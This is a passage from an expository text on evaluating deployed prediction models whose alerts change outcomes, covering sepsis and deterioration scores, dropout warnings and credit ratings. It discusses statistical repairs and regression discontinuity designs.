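| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
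| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rise means harm in half of the table's rows and benefit in the other half. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before they had a model, a case that van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work. They recommend the table only for reviewing models already deployed without proper evaluation.

They also simulated the simple hospital with a range of ordinary treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors follow a similar policy in practice when they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a bad predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Patients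 who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that line. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of these patients would receive ECMO.

Checking calibration does not solve the problem. In the same simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed anyone's chance of the outcome, because any change would move the observed rate away from a prediction that used to match it. Such a model can still be useful where treatment has drawbacks of its own. If it led the hospital to stop irradiating slow-growing tumours, survival and therefore calibration would not change, but half the patients would avoid the side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is therefore too strong in these cases.

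### When a useful alert seems to decay

The opposite mistake is to retire a model whose AUC fell because it worked, like the readmission model in the previous section. Monitoring proposals rarely allow for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. It proposes that hospitals formally test whether performance has dropped by more than a set margin. Such a test controls how often chance alone triggers a warning, but it does not show why performance dropped. It would trigger a warning at the hospital that prevented 100 readmissions, but not at the one that withdrew radiotherapy from the wrong patients. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from American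 and European regulators has the same weakness because it also centres on predictive performance.

Showing that a deployed model's AUC fell because the model helped is hard, since it requires knowing the outcomes when its forecasts are withheld. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed, may be an example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids improve survival. The developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a low figure could mean either that the model transfers badly to new hospitals or that its alerts were preventing the outcome.

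### Sepsis scores before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were recorded. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used the model's highest score in each stay up to a chosen moment. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal poor circulation).

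Staff had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore seems to have come from doctors who already suspected it. A score that reflects a doctor's suspicion can still predict withheld outcomes, so it may have skill in the strict sense, but it gives that doctor no new information. The result also makes it less likely that the model looked inaccurate because its alerts prevented sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model, so the alerts probably did not prevent many cases.

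The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not isolate how much the model relied on doctors' judgment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ending the evaluation at the first order also changes which patients remain, how common sepsis is among them and how far ahead the model must predict. These changes seem to have mattered in the Michigan data, where the score of a simple comparison model that used vital signs and patient history but no orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

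Two studies repeated this evaluation on the second version of the Epic model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems where staff received the model's alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and stored the scores without showing them to anyone.

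| Evaluation | Did staff see alerts? | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before signs of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, version 1 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues, version 2 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues, version 2 | No | 0.89 | No drop before cultures or antibiotics; 0.75 before lactate |

The second version maintains its performance far better. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, which matches their results for cultures and antibiotics but not the fall to 0.75 before the first lactate order. Another measure, which is higher when fewer of the flagged patients are false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. This suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients as well as the information in the scores.

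Of the three, the scores were withheld only in the silent run, so its 0.89 measures how well they rank patients by their risk when the scores are not disclosed. The live results range from 0.82 to 0.92, but the differences between them and the silent result do not estimate the effect of disclosure, because the hospitals had different patients and each health system had fitted the model to its own records.

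### Alarms that change the recorded label

Staff and software produce the labels in a log, so an alert can change a label without changing the patient's health. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ function to worsen around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient meets half the definition. A patient who gets no culture or antibiotics cannot count as a case, however ill they are.

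Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that the proportion of patients with sepsis did not change after launch and that all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The unchanged proportion is only partly reassuring, because alerts could add labels among flagged patients while other patients lost them, leaving the total the same. The earlier use of alerts makes a sudden change less likely, but it also means that the rate before launch can't show what the rate would be without alerts.

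The definition of sepsis also affects how early and how accurate a model appears. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore flag sepsis hours before that onset time and still be later than a good doctor. Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

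Records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, provide some direct evidence that staff behave differently after an alarm. The unit's BEACON model warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) analysed 114 days of its records, covering 212 patients. Staff ran a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. The researchers caution that this does not prove the alarms caused the extra tests, since a worsening patient could both set off the alarm and worry the doctor.

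Lactate above 2 mmol/L is part of BEACON's definition of circulatory failure, so extra testing could increase the number of recorded failures. Suppose alarms went off at random in half of all periods, and 20% of patients had high lactate whether or not an alarm sounded. If staff tested lactate 74% of the time after an alarm and 60% of the time otherwise, and untested patients were logged as healthy, recorded failure rates would be 14.8% after alarms and 12% otherwise. The random alarm would then have an AUC of about 0.53 instead of 0.5. The bias is small in this invented example, but it grows with the gap in testing rates. Leaving untested periods out of the analysis, as the model's developers did, removes the bias only if staff choose whom to test without regard to how ill the patients seem.

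### Statistical repairs and what they assume

Statisticians have several ways to estimate withheld outcomes from a live log. An invented example shows how they work and where they fail. A model gives 200 patients with identical records a 30% risk of readmission. 100 of them look frail at the bedside, but nobody records this. Without extra care, 50 of the frail patients and 10 of the others would be readmitted, so the 30% forecast is exactly right. Doctors give extra care to 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the others. Among those who don't get it, 10 of the 20 frail patients and 8 of the 80 others are readmitted. The log therefore shows 18 readmissions among the 100 patients who got no extra care.

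Coston and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should train and evaluate risk tools on the outcome each case would have under a fixed baseline treatment, which may be no treatment. The simplest way to do this is to train a model on the untreated cases and apply it to everyone. This assumes that treated and untreated people with the same records have the same underlying risk. That assumption is false in this example, so the method estimates the risk at 18% and makes a perfect forecast look much too high.

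A variant takes the treatment's effect from randomized trials instead of from the log. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this to heart disease, using the records of 4 million people in Britain. They note that ordinary models often estimate the effect of blood-pressure drugs in the wrong direction, presumably because doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. Fixing the effect at its trial value avoids that error, but the trial's effect must also hold for these patients, and the method still assumes no unrecorded common causes. If a drug has lowered someone's blood pressure from 140 to 130 by a repeat visit, a model that includes both the drug and the new reading counts the benefit twice. Sperrin and colleagues correct this by using the reading from before treatment.

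**Inverse probability weighting.** This method makes the untreated patients stand in for everyone with similar records. If only one in five patients of a given kind went untreated, each of those counts five times. For outcomes $Y_i$ and records $X_i$, the estimated risk without treatment is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{untreated}} Y_i / e(X_i)}{\sum_{i\ \text{untreated}} 1/e(X_i)},$$

where $e(X_i)$ is the chance that a patient with that record goes untreated. Analysts can put the same weights into a Brier score or an AUC.

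If doctors had recorded frailty, each of the 20 untreated frail patients would count five times and each of the 80 other untreated patients 1.25 times. The estimate would be $(10 \times 5 + 8 \times 1.25)/200$, the correct 30%. Without frailty in the data, every patient has the same record and the same 50% chance of going untreated, so the weights are equal and the estimate is again 18%.

Weighting untreated patients to estimate outcomes without treatment requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of going untreated. If only one in a hundred patients of some kind went untreated, that patient counts for a hundred and the estimate becomes very unstable. If a rule treats everyone above a cut-off, there are no untreated patients above it to weight. Such a rule does allow a regression discontinuity analysis, which compares patients just above and just below the cut-off, and researchers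 have applied this method to the Epic Deterioration Index, a hospital score. Usual practice normally treats some patients, so outcomes without the score differ from outcomes without treatment. To estimate outcomes without the score, the analyst has to weight each case by the probability of its treatment decision under usual practice, divided by the probability of that decision with the score on display.

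*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a rougher weighting for end-of-life care, which gives less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Deaths that followed a decision to withdraw treatment would then count for less. But most of the remaining weight would fall on patients whom doctors had thought worth treating, and their survival is weak evidence about the others.

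**Correction by causal domain shift.** Boeken and colleagues treat the periods with and without disclosed scores as two "domains" and look for recorded variables $Z$ that carry the whole effect of disclosure. They call such a set a *domain pivot*. Once an analyst knows a patient's features $x$ and the pivot, knowing whether staff saw the score must add nothing about the outcome. Then

$$m_0(x) = E\big[\,E[Y \mid x, Z, \text{disclosed}]\;\big|\;x, \text{withheld}\,\big].$$

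The inner average comes from the live log, and the outer one from an earlier period without disclosure. The previous section's calculation with doctors' intended treatments is a special case. In general, the earlier period needs records only of features and pivots, not outcomes, which helps when an outcome such as five-year survival takes a long time to observe. Boeken and colleagues show that the same approach can estimate the effect of switching a system on or off or retraining it, and can also handle missing outcomes.

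Like that calculation, the general method fails when treatment depends on unrecorded judgement. If doctors gave extra care to frail-looking patients before the hospital had scores, and to patients with high scores afterwards, the better outcomes of the high-scoring patients make the old practice look more successful than it was. The method also fails if the score affects outcomes through something nobody records, such as a nurse looking in more often.

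### Rejected applicants

Lenders also face a problem statisticians call *selective labels*, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns what the applicants it rejected would have done. Some of those applicants would have been refused even by a loan officer without a score, so they would have neither repaid nor defaulted in that case either. To evaluate the score on every applicant, the bank must first specify a loan, such as the standard amount at the standard rate, and ask who would have repaid it.

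Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The bank's system gives 800 of them a 10% chance of default and the other 200 a 40% chance. The bank lends only to the 800, and 80 of them default, exactly as predicted. Because all the borrowers have the same score, the AUC among them is 0.5, and the loan records contain no evidence about whether the score ranks people correctly.

We can still calculate the best and worst cases. If all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the Brier score for all 1,000 applicants is 0.104, the base rate is 8% and the skill score is about −41%. If all of them would have defaulted, the skill score is about +29%. The mild assumption that rejected applicants are at least as risky as borrowers raises the lower limit only to −20%. The score beats the base rate if more than about 26% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, but we cannot determine from the log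 whether they would have.

The repairs above can narrow the range if loan officers sometimes approved people with high scores. But an officer may have had a good reason to approve them that never reached the file, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment. Those borrowers would then be safer than the rejected applicants they stand in for, and the bank would conclude that its score exaggerates risk.

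### What a log can still establish

Some faults can be seen without knowing the withheld outcomes. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour. In the log, the predicted risk also fell from 0.18 when the last lactate result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for a sign of improvement. An earlier offline test had found only a minor effect because it left out the periods with missing measurements.

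Analyses of a log can also be checked against trial results. If an analysis implies that a treatment with proven benefits does harm, a likely reason is that unrecorded judgement influenced who was treated. Estimates from the same log of the risk if treatment were withheld then deserve little trust. Agreement with the trials supports those estimates less strongly than disagreement undermines them, because two errors can cancel.

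Bounds can sometimes rule out a claim that no repair could test reliably. In the readmission example, 100 of the 200 patients received no extra care, and 18 of them were readmitted. Without extra care, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the other patients would have been readmitted, so the overall risk without it must lie between 9% and 59%. That range is too wide to choose between 18% and 30%, but it rules out a model that gave these patients a 70% risk of readmission without extra care.

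Van Amsterdam and colleagues think hospitals may sometimes need to track treatments and outcomes over time, as well as accuracy, in important groups of patients. In the radiotherapy example, this would show that treatment had stopped and survival had fallen among patients with fast-growing tumours. A new drug or a change in admissions could produce a similar pattern, so they think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. For BEACON, such a trial could also measure every patient's lactate on a fixed schedule, so that alarms would not affect who gets the test that defines the outcome.

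## Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off

Few organisations randomise which scores their staff see, but many use a fixed cut-off to turn scores into labels, which makes a regression discontinuity possible. Suppose a school flags every student whose predicted chance of dropping out is 20% or more. If students at 20.1% drop out less often than students at 19.9%, the flag is the likely reason. The score compared with the cut-off is called the *running variable*.

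### The jump at the cut-off

Let $c$ be the cut-off, and let $Y(\text{high})$ and $Y(\text{low})$ be the outcomes a case would have with a high-risk label and with a low-risk label. The jump is the average outcome as scores approach the cut-off from above, minus the average outcome as they approach it from below:

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s].$$

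This difference equals $E[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{low}) \mid S = c]$, the label's average effect on cases at the cut-off, if the average outcome under each label would change smoothly with the score. This is the *continuity assumption*. Students with higher scores may be more likely to drop out, as long as their risk under each label would not jump at 20%. The assumption fails if the school also uses the 20% line for something else, such as assigning students to a smaller class.

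Hardly any cases lie exactly at the cut-off, so analysts usually fit one straight line to the outcomes just above it and another to those just below, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The *bandwidth* $h$ is the distance from the cut-off within which they include cases. A wide bandwidth includes more cases, but a straight line may fit them badly. The error from a poor fit grows roughly with $h^2$, while the error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases inside the bandwidth.

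A design is *sharp* if every case gets the treatment the rule indicates and *fuzzy* if some do not. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) illustrates the fuzzy kind with 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Guidance recommended a scan with contrast dye when the result exceeded a cut-off, usually 500 ng/mL, but doctors did not always follow it. The researchers wanted to know whether the dye damaged the kidneys. Patients averaged about 60 years old above the cut-off and about 50 below it, so a simple comparison would have mixed the dye's effect with that of age. The age difference was much smaller near the cut-off.

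Crossing the cut-off changed a standard measure of kidney function by only −0.1 units. Dividing this by the change in the proportion of patients scanned gives the effect of a scan on patients whose doctors followed the rule, which was −0.4 units (95% interval −4.9 to 4.0). Both calculations are useful for an AI label. The label is often sharp, because the software shows it for every case above the line, but the tutoring or extra care that follows is fuzzy.

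Analysts can look for signs that the two sides are not comparable. A *density test* checks whether the number of cases jumps at the cut-off, which could mean that someone moved cases across it. Age, income and other background details should not jump either. Analysts can also try other bandwidths, look for jumps at false cut-offs and leave out the cases nearest the cut-off. Cattaneo and Titiunik stress that passing these checks does not prove the design valid, and that the estimate applies only to cases near the cut-off.

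### From the jump to skill

The jump is the disclosure effect of one label compared with another, at a single score. It does not measure skill, because the withheld rate $m_0(s)$ is practically the same just above and just below the line and so cancels out. The size of the jump depends on how people respond to the labels, so it can be large for a lottery whose labels lenders trust and zero for an excellent score whose labels everyone ignores.

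Outcomes further from the cut-off do contain evidence of skill if the people who act on the system see only the label. The test that follows is an inference from the definitions of withheld outcomes and disclosure effects, and not an established method. Call all the cases with the same label a *band*, and let $d_L(s)$ be the average effect of disclosing label $L$, compared with disclosing nothing, on cases with score $s$. For two scores $s_1 < s_2$ in the same band, the recorded rates differ by

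$$m_1(s_2) - m_1(s_1) = \big[m_0(s_2) - m_0(s_1)\big] + \big[d_L(s_2) - d_L(s_1)\big].$$

Nobody sees the difference between the two scores, so nobody can react to it. If the label also has the same effect at both scores, the last bracket is zero, and the slope of recorded outcomes within the band equals the slope of withheld outcomes.

If each label has a constant effect, an analyst can join the bands by subtracting the jump $\tau$ from the recorded rates above the cut-off, which gives $m_0(s) + d_{\text{low}}$ at every score. The unknown constant $d_{\text{low}}$ does not affect the variance of $m_0$, the part of the Brier skill score that measures how well the scores sort cases by risk, but it does affect the penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The analyst can therefore estimate how well the scores sort cases but not whether their values are right, unless people treat cases with a low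 label as they would treat cases with no label. If the cut-off instead decides whether anyone sees a score, as the 200,000-dollar line once did in Argentina's credit registry, the analyst can compare disclosure with no disclosure directly.

Suppose two lenders have borrowers with scores spread evenly from 10% to 30%. Their loan officers see only the label "low risk" or "high risk", with a cut-off at 20%. The "high risk" label leads to a higher interest rate, which adds 6 percentage points to the default rate, while the "low risk" label has no effect. At lender A, the scores equal the withheld risks. At lender B, the scores are random and every borrower has a withheld risk of 20%.

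| Hidden score | Label | A: withheld | A: recorded | B: withheld | B: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Just under 20% | Low | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Just over 20% | High | 20% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | High | 30% | 36% | 20% | 26% |

At both lenders, the recorded default rate jumps by 6 points at the cut-off. Within each band, it rises by 10 points at lender A and stays flat at lender B. Subtracting 6 points from the recorded rates above the cut-off gives the withheld rates at both lenders. The skill score is about +2% at lender A and about −2% at lender B. Lender A's skill score is low because its borrowers' risks are not very different. Lender B's scores still have an AUC of about 0.54 on recorded outcomes, but the label accounts for all of the excess over the chance level of 0.5.

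The assumption that the effect is constant will often be wrong. If a high-risk label brings help that halves everyone's risk, it also halves the slope within the high band, and the score looks less skilled than it is. If a higher interest rate harms already struggling borrowers most, the slope is too steep. The label might also prompt an officer to open the file and respond to the same details that the score summarises.

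A lottery cannot produce a slope in any of these ways, because a random hidden number is unrelated both to people's risks and to how they respond to a label. A clear slope therefore means that the score contains some information about the cases, though that information might be about who responds to the label. This holds only if officers cannot see the number. If they can, they could charge more at 30% than at 21%, and even random scores would produce a slope.

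### Corporate ratings under a national ceiling

Credit rating agencies have traditionally kept a company's rating at or below that of its country. When an agency downgrades the country, companies at this ceiling are likely to be downgraded too, while companies rated slightly lower are more likely to keep their ratings. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to study downgrades that do not reflect bad news about the company itself.

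The 73 companies at or above the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% to 17.7% of capital in the year of the country's downgrade. Similar companies below the ceiling cut theirs by only 2.6 percentage points. Bond yields also rose more for the first group. Almeida and colleagues matched companies on country, year, size, debt, government ownership and other characteristics instead of comparing only those within a narrow bandwidth, so their method is related to regression discontinuity but isn't a strict example of it.

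Weaker finances are an unlikely explanation because the companies that cut investment most had started with the better ratings. These companies might still have differed in some unmatched way, such as how much they relied on investors who follow ratings. The estimate comes from periods of financial trouble, when companies find it hard to replace borrowed money by selling shares, so ratings may matter less in calmer years. The study measures investment, so it shows that a lower rating can change what a company does, but not how often a lower rating leads to default.

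### Mortgages at a FICO score of 620

A FICO score of 620 was an important cut-off in American mortgage lending before the financial crisis. Lenders sold most subprime mortgages, which are higher-cost loans to riskier borrowers, to investors, who preferred borrowers with scores of at least 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) focused on subprime loans made between 2001 and 2006 with little documentation of the borrower's finances. Investors bought more than twice as many of these loans just above the cut-off as just below it.

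The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, although those borrowers were slightly safer judging by their scores. The difference was 10–25% of the average two-year default rate, which was about 5%. Keys and colleagues attribute this to lenders who expect to sell a loan having less reason to check what the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's income is stable. Loans with full documentation, which leave less to check, had a similar cut-off at 600. Investors bought twice as many loans just above that cut-off as just below it, but default rates did not differ significantly.

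Lenders rejected more of the bad risks at 619 than at 621, so the score looked less accurate in the loan records than it would have among all applicants. The FICO formula may still have ranked these applicants correctly. Borrowers cannot easily fine-tune their scores, and the number of loans jumped at 620 because lenders approved more people. The jump in defaults therefore reflects who got a loan as well as how a label affected a given borrower.

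Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620 but dispute the reason. They trace the cut-off to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. In the 1990s these companies told lenders to use credit score cut-offs to decide how closely to examine applicants, and lenders' software began to apply the rule. In data that included the loans lenders kept, the number of loans and the default rate jumped at both 620 and 660, but the proportion sold did not.

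Keys and colleagues replied that these data mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms might buy. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, without a jump in sales, among loans too large for the two companies to buy. Bubb and Kaufman's case seems stronger, because Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold and so could not show whether the chance of a sale changed at 620.

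A regression discontinuity measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the cut-off. A bank that wanted to test the effect of an AI system's "high risk" label would have to make sure no other rule, such as a lower loan limit or a second review, applied at the same cut-off.

### Ratings that moved across the line

The comparison can also fail when raters push selected cases over the cut-off. In March 2016 the European Central Bank announced that the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area) would buy corporate bonds. To qualify, a bond needed an investment-grade rating (BBB− or higher) from at least one of four recognised agencies.

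*Quantitative Easing and Credit Rating Agencies* (Abidi, Falagiarda and Miquel-Flores, 2022) followed about 1,750 bonds from January 2015 to December 2017. After the announcement, upgrades were concentrated among bonds just below the line. About 17% of bonds with a best rating of BB+ in March 2016 were eligible by the end of 2017, far more than expected from the agencies' historical upgrade rates. Bonds with lower ratings seldom became eligible.

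Among companies with bonds in several currencies, the upgrades appeared only for bonds in euros, the only ones that qualified for purchase. The purchases made borrowing cheaper, but if that had made the companies safer and the upgrades accurate, their bonds in other currencies should have been upgraded too, since a safer company should be better able to repay all its bonds. Ratings from three agencies that the Eurosystem did not recognise showed no similar rise, although those agencies had rated only 284 of the bonds. Abidi and colleagues think that the recognised agencies, whose income comes from the companies they rate, had more to gain from a generous upgrade at this cut-off than elsewhere, and that companies also pressed for upgrades.

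By 2017, the BBB− group probably included bonds that agencies had raised above the cut-off because of the rule. Comparing this group with the remaining BB+ bonds would mix the effect of the rating with the reasons for the upgrade. Abidi and colleagues avoided this by sorting bonds by their ratings at the time of the announcement. Similar problems could arise with AI scores if a loan officer reruns an application with a different income figure or a nurse repeats a measurement because the patient is close to the alert threshold. A density test can detect such movement in a finely graded score, but it is much less useful for letter grades.

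### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Since 2012, Wisconsin's public schools have used a statistical model called the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 details about students and their schools to estimate each student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system's scores for about 215,000 eighth-grade students, most of them 13 or 14 years old.

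The state turns these scores into labels using a cut-off of 0.785 and a margin for error, which is about 0.03 for most students. A student is high-risk if the score plus the margin is below 0.785, low-risk if the score minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. This puts the dividing lines at predicted graduation chances of about 75.5% and 81.5%. Roughly 11% of students get the high-risk label, and the state advises schools to help them first.

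About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80. The predicted probabilities of graduating on time were too low, and more so for some groups than others. White students with a score of around 0.35 and non-White students with a score of around 0.6 both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore have favoured White students over non-White students at equal risk.

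Perdomo and colleagues then estimated the effect of the labels by comparing students within 0.01 of each dividing line, in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Students compared | Change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

The high-risk label may have helped students by prompting schools to act, which would make it a mildly self-defeating forecast, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Background characteristics were similar on both sides of the cut-offs. The estimated effect of the high-risk label was 5.7 points with half the bandwidth and 2.4 points with double the bandwidth, and both intervals included zero. Even with a statewide system, only a small fraction of students were close enough to a cut-off to be useful for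 this comparison.

The intervals also provide evidence about predictive skill. The labels could have created the graduation gap only by harming the students they marked as risky. At the pessimistic ends of the two intervals, the labels lowered graduation by 2.7 and 2.0 points, which together account for less than 5 of the 27 points separating low-risk from high-risk students. If the labels had similar effects on students further from the cut-offs, the gap must mostly reflect differences that already existed. If the labels helped, the gap would have been larger without them.

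The within-band test gives weaker support here because schools can see the scores as well as the labels. Graduation rates rose fairly steadily with the score across its whole range, including within the bands. Schools that saw the scores were presumably more likely to give extra help to the lowest-scoring students, which would have made the rise less steep. The rise is therefore more likely to understate the system's skill than to exaggerate it, unless low scores led schools to give up on students.

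Perdomo and colleagues also tried to detect influence by training one model on students' characteristics and another on the same characteristics plus the system's predictions. The AUCs were 0.862 and 0.863, so the predictions added almost nothing. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that this method works only if predictions vary between students with the same characteristics. In Wisconsin, the only such variation came from retraining the model each year, which may not have been enough.

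The system's skill depends on the reference forecast. Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only facts about each student's school and district, such as size, budget and average income. Adding details about the individual student, such as attendance and test scores, reduced the squared error by about 10%. Most of the system's advantage over the statewide graduation rate could therefore have come from information about which school a student attended. In Wisconsin, five schools account for 10% of all dropouts.

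Labels can also affect some students more than others. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024) describes a regression discontinuity study of warning flags in a large school district in the south-eastern United States. The flags reduced chronic absence by 1.3 points, or 22%, among better-off students, but had no significant effect among disadvantaged students. If disadvantaged students tend to have higher risk scores, the effect of a flag will vary with the score within a band. An analyst could reduce this problem by running the within-band test separately for each group.

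### An alert for hospital patients

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates which hospital patients are about to get seriously worse. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for a study of this kind of alert, describes a formula that turns 31 clinical measurements into a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied the index in four general medicine units at one American hospital. When a patient's score crossed the cut-off, the system alerted the nurses and doctors, who then assessed the patient together using an agreed procedure. The outcome was any escalation in care, meaning a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

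Of 9,938 patients admitted during the study, 963 had scores close enough to the cut-off for the main analysis. Among patients at the cut-off, escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common for those who triggered the alert, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be anything from slight to very large. Gallo and colleagues found no jump in the patients' measured characteristics at the cut-off. Part of the reduction might reflect a change in how staff responded, since a doctor already at the bedside because of an alert may not need to call the rapid response team.

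This result shows that an alert and the procedure attached to it can help patients, but the index could still be a poor forecaster. Even a mediocre alert can do good if it brings a capable team to patients who need attention. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer, predicted deterioration better than the Epic index. NEWS alerts were at least 20% more likely to be correct. At the high-risk cut-off, NEWS typically gave 8 hours' warning and the Epic index 1 hour.

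### When an alert changes later scores

A patient in hospital for a week may have hundreds of scores, but a regression discontinuity analysis needs one score per patient. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the outcome. This correctly identifies who triggered an alert, but the highest score may come after an earlier alert has already changed the patient's care. Gallo and colleagues acknowledged that possibility, and *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows that such feedback can reverse the apparent effect of the alert.

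Hait's model assesses each patient twice. The two scores are independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 or above triggers an alert. Without treatment, a patient's risk of a bad outcome is 40% plus 20 percentage points times the second score they would have had without an earlier alert. An alert at either assessment reduces the risk by 4 points. In one version, an alert at the first assessment also lowers the second score by 1.

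Patients whose highest score is just below 0 never triggered an alert. Half of them scored highest at the first assessment, and their second scores average −0.5. The other half scored highest at the second assessment, so their second scores are about 0. The whole group's second scores therefore average −0.25, which gives a risk of 35%.

The patients just above 0 are less healthy. Some crossed the cut-off at the first assessment, and the alert then kept their second score below 0, however ill they would otherwise have become. Without the alert, their second scores would have averaged 0. The remaining patients crossed the cut-off at the second assessment, with a score of about 0. The whole group would therefore have had a risk of 40% without treatment, and treatment reduces it to 36%. The analyst compares 36% with 35% and concludes that the alert raised the risk by 1 point, when the alert reduced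 the risk by 4 points.

A density test might reveal the problem in this version, because highest scores are 50% more common just above 0 than just below it. But suppose the first alert lowers the second score by 1 for half the patients and raises it by 1 for the other half. The false 1-point rise is the same, but the density does not jump. Hait notes that AI scores may well move in both directions, since successful treatment can lower a later score while the extra tests and monitoring after an alert can raise it.

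Larger samples make the wrong estimate look more certain. In Hait's simulations of this second version, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients and only 32.5% of the time with 200,000. A narrower bandwidth did not help, and neither did a machine-learning adjustment for patients' other characteristics.

Hait proposes solving this by using each patient's first score, which no alert could have affected. Some patients who are just below the cut-off at first will trigger an alert later, so the design is fuzzy. In the example, crossing the cut-off at the first assessment lowers the risk by 2 points and raises the chance of ever triggering an alert by 50 percentage points. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the correct 4-point reduction.

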